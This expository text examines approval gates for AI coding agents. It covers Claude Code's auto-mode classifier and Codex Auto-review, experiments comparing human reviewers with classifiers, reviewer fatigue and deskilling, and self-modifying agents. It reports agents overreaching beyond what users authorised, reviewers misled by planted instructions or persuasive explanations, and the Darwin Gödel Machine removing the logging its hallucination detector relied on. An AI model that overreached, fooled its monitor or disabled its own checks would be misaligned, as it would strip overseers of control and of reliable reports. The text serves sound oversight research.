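For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about whether to approve an action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button turns an approval into a standing rule even if the user gave it out of fatigue.

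### The modes that replaced the prompt

Claude Code now has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *permission modes* sets out:

| Mode | What happens to the agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands run inside the working folder; most other commands need approval |
| Plan | Claude investigates and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it |
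| Auto | A second model checks actions and blocks those it judges too risky |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would have caused a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs at once |

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. It has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that have configured Claude Code for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for most automated runs with no user present. In these automated runs, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless someone has arranged for approval in advance.

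Under Baum and Laux's test, this change moves the developer from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because the agent now carries on if she does nothing. A program now operates the approval gate. She can put herself back in the loop for particular commands by writing "ask" rules, which prompt her even in auto mode.

### What the classifier checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, divides the agent's actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files run without a check because they can't change anything, as do commands that the user has allowed by a narrow rule. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, on the reasoning that developers can review and undo them through version control, which records changes to the code. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files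 elsewhere on the computer.

Auto mode suspends the very broad allow rules that many users have written. A rule that allowed every Python program, for example, would let some of the potentially most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

For each action it checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote, along with the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Removing the results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

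Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overreaching actions when its input included the agent's text and the tool results. With only tool calls as input, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without the tool results, Anthropic's classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent has made something up. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the name in a list or invented it. The approval screen for orders-copy dealt with unreliable explanations by adding facts from the database server, whereas the classifier has to decide with less information.

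#### What counts as permission

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, however the command is written. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess the script's contents. It then checks whether the user authorised that effect. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and asking "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending secrets outside the company, and changing the agent's own permission settings.

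A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission has to be specific. For example, a force-push replaces a project's shared history with the agent's version, which can erase colleagues' work. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" is not enough to permit one, because the user also has to name the branch. The permission normally covers one action. These limits serve a similar purpose to tying an approval to a hash, but they depend on a model's interpretation of a sentence, so they can fail in ways that comparing two hashes can't.

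Users can also prohibit actions in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any push until the user lifts the ban. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message containing the ban. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

### Two stages and a limit on blocks

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees and on two sets of dangerous actions:

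| Test set | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast check would wrongly stop about 850, and the second stage would release all but about 40 of them. But the second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught.

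When an action is blocked, the session continues, and Claude is told to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in total, Claude Code returns to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so they point to a persistent cause: either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't do, or the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems, which Anthropic describes as the usual reason.

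During an automated run, no one is available to approve an action. In March, Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, so a long job isn't cut short, but a misbehaving agent gets more attempts.

### What the classifier missed

The 17% false-negative rate comes from 52 actions, of which the classifier allowed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set probably underrepresents overreach that nobody noticed.

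In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier failed to block a dangerous action, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to the shared code, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

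*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from April, tested auto mode on 128 harder tasks, written so that the user's aim was clear but the target, extent or risk of the action was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because the classifier never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

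Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Both tests indicate the same weakness in deciding how far a vague request extends. A user can reduce the risk by making precise requests, such as "Delete the three branches I merged last week" instead of "clean up".

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. In OpenAI's usual setting, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval before going beyond it. The user reviews these requests by default, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes having a separate agent answer them instead.

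To illustrate how a reviewing agent reduces interruptions, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

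Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, so it could check whether "job abc123" exists and who owns it. But seeing the messages and results also exposes it to the persuasive explanations and planted instructions that Anthropic removes. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

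Auto-review also ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The catch rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because Anthropic used real incidents. The approval rate measures agreement with users, so if users had approved some harmful requests by reflex, the reviewer would score higher by approving them too.

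### The experiment with 1,053 testers

By August 2026 Anthropic had directly compared people with its classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran in any session.

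The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, which is enough to work out the remaining figures:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

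Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would explain part of the decline.

#### How far the result extends

Anthropic tested its own product shortly before making it the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially those about prompt injection.

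The true figure for developers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had little to lose, whereas a developer has a much stronger reason to stop a command that would erase her own company's database, and she knows which database it is. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual.

Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for either side in this experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all the dangerous commands. The 0.4% rate from March makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own employees.

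Even with generous allowances for all this, the gap is very large. If real developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would catch about 54% of clearly dangerous commands, still well short of 89%. The result is good evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard. It is much weaker evidence about subtle overreach, because the commands were clearly dangerous, and both people and classifiers find it harder to catch an action that looks like a sensible next step.

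*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a less one-sided result. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some approved each action, some relied on automatic review by a model, and some wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

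Standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than individual approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. People who wrote rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, then approved most of the overreach when prompted. Individual approval blocked about 6 points more than automatic review, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups this small. The 18 actions involved emails and purchases, which are easier to judge than a long series of shell commands, and the model that did the automatic review was not Anthropic's classifier.

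### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. A model then rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

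This avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but flagged sessions are a selected sample. Suppose that each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions out of 100,000, and that the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones. Seriously harmful sessions would make up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions, even though the modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because they work on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish that it causes less harm.

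Anthropic describes individual actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic had two outside companies test auto mode against attacks. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks in the first test and 7% in the second, after Anthropic had improved it. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never received, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

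In prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against the same OpenAI model with full access. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

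### Changes that still need a person

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and its current documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. These cautions are consistent with the experiment, which compared the classifier with people who mostly approved actions without checking them.

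A team can follow the advice by leaving routine commands to the classifier and writing "ask" rules for a few actions, such as releasing software to customers or changing a live database. Fewer prompts should help, but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so the remaining prompts also need to be better.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what a better approval prompt might contain. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoices, which a prompt showing only the next action would not reveal.

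They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied what the prompt displayed:

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
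| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the short description, these volunteers caught 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. But reviewing was their only task, and half the requests were harmful, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless commands before a harmful one. Volunteers also took about twice as long to answer the best prompt as the short description, which is acceptable for a weekly database change but not for every command.

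## How often human reviewers catch errors

Reviewers' catch rates vary widely. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 14% of clearly dangerous commands, and doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the faulty ones. With the best approval prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers refused 76% of harmful requests, but half of the requests they saw were harmful. A psychologist explained much of this in 1983.

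### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to deal with problems. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Yet designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, often with little support.

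One of these tasks is watching for rare faults. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must detect the faults instead, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails.

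An approval gate removes part of this problem by alerting the reviewer to every request. But if 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, she has little reason from experience to look hard at the next one. Someone on the loop, who has to notice when to stop a running agent, still faces the whole problem.

Skills also fade without use. An operator who has only watched for months may be out of practice, and he usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge feared that the plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also needed time to learn what the plant was doing, so some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift, which an engineer woken by an alarm at night cannot do.

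Bainbridge wrote that a person has "an impossible task" when monitoring a computer that is used because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The monitor can't check the computer's decisions step by step as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. A reviewer is in this position when an agent proposes a restart after reading 400 log files.

Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people who see the AI's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. For example, an engineer who first reads "restart prod-api" may then look at the memory graph for reasons to restart. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

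A reviewer who notices a problem may still lack the time to investigate it, the information to prove it, or the authority to stop a release that her manager has promised to a customer.

### Do people improve on the AI's decisions?

Reviewers can catch errors, but they can also overrule correct decisions, which a catch rate doesn't measure. To measure both effects, researchers compare the final results of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

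Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision, much as they would at an approval gate. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average is 2.3 points lower.

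People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

One research team in the sample ran the same experiment with different tasks, which shows the pattern clearly:

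| Task | People alone | AI alone | People deciding with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

With the hotel reviews, people who could overrule the AI got about four fewer answers right per 100 than the AI alone, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust themselves over the AI.

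This is evidence against any plan to have non-experts check an expert system. It is weaker evidence against approval gates for dangerous actions, because average accuracy usually weights every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly refuses ten restarts but stops one deletion of the live customer database lowers the agent's accuracy and still leaves the company better off.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), so the problem has persisted with better AI. The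 extraction may contain errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were not told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback.

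Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. An explanation may simply persuade people unless they can find out how often it is wrong. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. Approval gates tend to resemble the studies without feedback, because reviewers seldom learn what an approved command did unless it caused obvious damage.

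### Correcting biased recommendations

Lawmakers often expect reviewers to correct discrimination as well as mistakes, and some evidence suggests they can. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiting software's recommendations with recruiters' choices, using a gender-fairness score where higher means fairer. The software's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' choices from those recommendations scored 0.791, and candidates they found by searching without the recommendations scored 0.813. Selections were fairest when recruiters went through the recommendations and then also searched for themselves.

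A score for a whole group of candidates doesn't show whether a recruiter noticed that any particular recommendation was unfair. The recruiters may just have had different preferences from the software, which would help only as long as those preferences were fairer.

A warning about bias may help people who wouldn't notice it themselves. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts made parole decisions in cases that varied by sex, ethnicity and reoffending. They judged 16 cases with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 in which an explanation also indicated low or high bias. The explanations made their decisions fairer. But the experimenters simulated the bias levels with a random number generator, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning, not whether a company could produce an accurate one.

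People don't always defer to an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that people in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Overruling an algorithm can make decisions better or worse. One study in the review found a group of judges who outperformed the algorithm. Another found longer sentences for black convicts, which suggests that judges' own bias may account for some of their departures from the algorithm's advice.

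It can also be unclear what counts as an error when the concern is discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a provider of hiring software may define fairness by a statistical measure, while the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends more on context and judicial intuition. Two competent overseers could disagree about the same rejection without either having missed anything. Catch rates are most meaningful for errors such as a wrong dose or the wrong database, where people agree afterwards on what should have happened.

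### Do reviewers lose their skills?

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

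Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

The doctors may have started to wait for the software to point things out, but the study can't establish that, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. It found no direct evidence of doctors losing skills beyond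 this study.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
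|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that these doctors' rate after AI was removed was no different from their starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one. The trial also excluded growths under 5 mm, which are easier to overlook. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, describes that study's results as reassuring too.

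The two studies give good reason to worry about skill loss but don't establish that it happens. They followed people for months or a few years, which is too short to test Bainbridge's greater concern about people who never learn to do the work unaided.

### Critics of oversight rules

*Humans in the Loop* cites Ben Green's count of over forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an unreliable fraud score. If an official reviews each case, the agency can tell critics that she makes every decision instead of having to defend the score, even if she agrees with it almost every time.

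Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before putting it into use. The public could then review the agency's case. This requirement seems right for laws that lift a duty once a person has looked at an output, like California's exception for AI-written medical messages. There is less reason to abolish a review that nobody uses as an excuse. A check that catches a third of errors is still useful if it rarely turns correct decisions into wrong ones and the people responsible for it are honest that it misses the other two-thirds.

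Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a related mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they notice that an algorithm is bad at something, such as allowing for unusual circumstances, and add a human because humans are good at it. But an official who can do this with a full file and an hour to spare may be unable to when she has only a score and 200 cases to clear by Friday. Bainbridge had already objected in 1983 that such lists ignore how people and machines work together. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to regulate the combined system, including its design and the organisation around it, and cite railways and nuclear reactors as fields where the law does so.

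The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when she is blamed for an accident involving a system she barely controlled. The blame she absorbs protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, something they had rarely practised. The captain of the USS John S. McCain was in a similar position. Better review would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests can still be blamed for approving the other 10%.

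Human reviewers can stop serious errors. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a reviewer stopped malicious code that an AI model had submitted to a real software project. One case can't establish how often reviewers catch errors, but it is evidence that human review is more than a formality.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in human performance, often treated as a weakness, is indispensable, and that few common safety measures would work without it. For example, the engineer who reviews the deletion of orders-copy can call the finance team when something seems odd, even if no procedure tells her to. Bainbridge similarly found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

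### Remedies with and without evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to help reviewers in their position paper, which reports no trials of its own. Some of the ideas come from earlier experiments, while others are new:

| Remedy | In the server example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | The engineer writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the agent's | Experiment on AI advice |
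| Breaks | A colleague takes over after an hour of approvals | Experiments on vigilance |
| Rotation | The engineer does some repairs herself and reviews the agent's on other days | Flight-simulation experiment; doubtful result in colonoscopy |
| Skill practice | Once a month she restores a database without the agent | Mainly argument from older automation |
| Separate roles | The reviewer's bonus doesn't depend on fast repairs | Argument |
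| Track questions | The company checks whether she still asks for more evidence when the stakes rise | New and untested |
| Track the agent's style | The company checks whether the agent's proposals become more confident as she tires | New and untested |

Requiring reviewers to commit to a diagnosis first deliberately adds a mental step before approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice. People may also like systems with these steps less, which gives developers under pressure to please users a reason to leave the steps out. The steps also take time. A written diagnosis is reasonable before someone deletes a database, but a developer who had to write one before every file edit would soon give perfunctory answers.

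Older evidence on rotation is encouraging. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people in a flight simulation noticed more automation failures after briefly doing the automated task by hand. But the Polish study is a reason for caution. After the software was introduced, whether doctors used it depended on the date, and they still did nearly half of the examinations without it. They were in effect already rotating, so if their skills did decline, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

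Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training. For a company using an AI agent, that spending could offset some of what it saves on staff.

Giving people only the part of the work they do better may be more promising than asking them to check everything. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work between people and AI did better than the rest. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that had assigned separate tasks in advance. At the shop, a program could check whether a backup exists, and the engineer could decide whether anyone still needs the data.

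Nearly all this evidence comes from other kinds of work. Someone who approves an agent's commands for months may respond differently from a volunteer in a one-hour experiment, so a company that adopts a remedy needs a way to measure whether it helps.

### Habituation testing

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks use habituation testing to measure whether reviewers still look at what they approve. The system occasionally inserts a wrong but harmless action among the agent's real requests. It records whether the reviewer catches the action, and intercepts it either way. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and cite airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

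For the server agent, a planted request might be to restart the test copy of prod-api, with evidence that plainly concerns a different application. If the engineer presses Approve, the gateway discards the command and shows her what she missed. The command has to be harmless in case the gateway fails to discard it, which rules out deleting the live database, for example.

The test needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 5 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. If she catches 20 out of 40, the range narrows to about 35% to 65%. If she reviews 200 requests a day and one in every 100 contains a planted error, she will see 40 planted errors in 20 working days. The company should also count the real requests that she wrongly refuses.

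Hsu and colleagues would use reviewers' catch rate to help decide how an agent is classified. In their scheme, an agent belongs to tier T2 if a person approves every material action, and to T3 if it handles whole tasks and asks a person for help when it needs it. A bank could not claim T2 just because its software displays an Approve button. If the logs showed that reviewers accepted requests by reflex, the agent would count as T3. Besides the catch rate, the evidence would include how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse a request. This answers part of Green's complaint, because the bank would have to show that its oversight works. The proposal is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues give no catch rates from using it.

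Bainbridge objected to planting errors because she thought that artificially raising the number of failures would make the operator stop trusting the system. She cited a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The effect on trust could be large. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the company plants one in every 100, about ten of every eleven errors the reviewer sees will be fake, and the agent will seem roughly eleven times as unreliable as it is.

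Telling the reviewer about each planted error right after her decision should limit the damage, since she can then discount it. It also gives her the feedback that most approval gates lack. Planted requests show how she behaves in normal work, whereas AESIA's forced-error mode is confined to test environments. The company should test the interception itself before relying on it.

A good score on planted errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the company's fakes, or catch obvious mistakes but miss the subtle overreach that automatic checks also miss. Managers may choose easy errors if their own targets depend on the score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change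 of task or retraining. A reprimand would give reviewers a good reason to refuse anything that looked unusual.

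## Testing and approving changes an AI system makes to itself

An engineer who approves a single restart is deciding about one event. If she instead approves a standing rule that the server agent proposes for itself, such as "Restart any application whose memory use passes 90%," her decision affects every later alarm, including one where a restart would destroy the evidence of an attack. A mistaken approval of a self-modification keeps doing damage until someone notices it. It can also change which proposals reach her later and what evidence comes with them.

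### What a system can change about itself

How hard a self-modification is to review and undo depends on which part of the system changes:

| What changes | How long it lasts | How readable it is | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note | Until someone edits or deletes it | Easy to read, though its effect is hard to predict | Delete it, along with anything the agent derived from it |
| Instructions | They apply to every task until replaced | Plain text | Restore the old file |
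| Skill or tool (a stored procedure or program that the agent reuses) | Until someone removes it | Readable by a programmer | Remove it and check the work the agent did with it |
| Permissions | Until they expire or someone revokes them | Short and exact, but their combined effect is easy to miss | Revoke them, though past actions remain |
| Harness code | It applies to every run until replaced | Readable, but an edit may be long | Restore the old version, if the agent could not alter the saved copies |
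| Weights | Until someone replaces them | Unreadable; a reviewer can only test them | Restore a saved copy, which also removes whatever else the model learned |

A change to one part of an agent can also spread to others. The server agent might note that a restart fixed prod-api, turn the note into a rule, and then write a script that applies the rule. Deleting the note would leave the rule and the script in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair changes derived from an earlier one, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning. Most of the work concerns keeping bad changes out or containing their immediate effects.

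Chen and colleagues also distinguish between whether a note is useful and how the agent is permitted to use it. The restart note may be a good record of what happened in January, but that doesn't give the agent permission to use it as a rule for every application.

### How self-improving agents work

Self-improving agents propose a change to themselves, test it, and keep or discard it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 used tests instead.

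Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe the system's self-modification loop. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Using a fixed prompt, the program then gives a model the parent's code, the parent's attempt at a programming task and the test results, and requests one improvement. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement. If the new version still works, it is archived with its score, even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may lead to a better version later.

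The Darwin Gödel Machine's published procedure has no step at which a person approves a version. Its tests were also an incomplete safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) reports that the system removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on.

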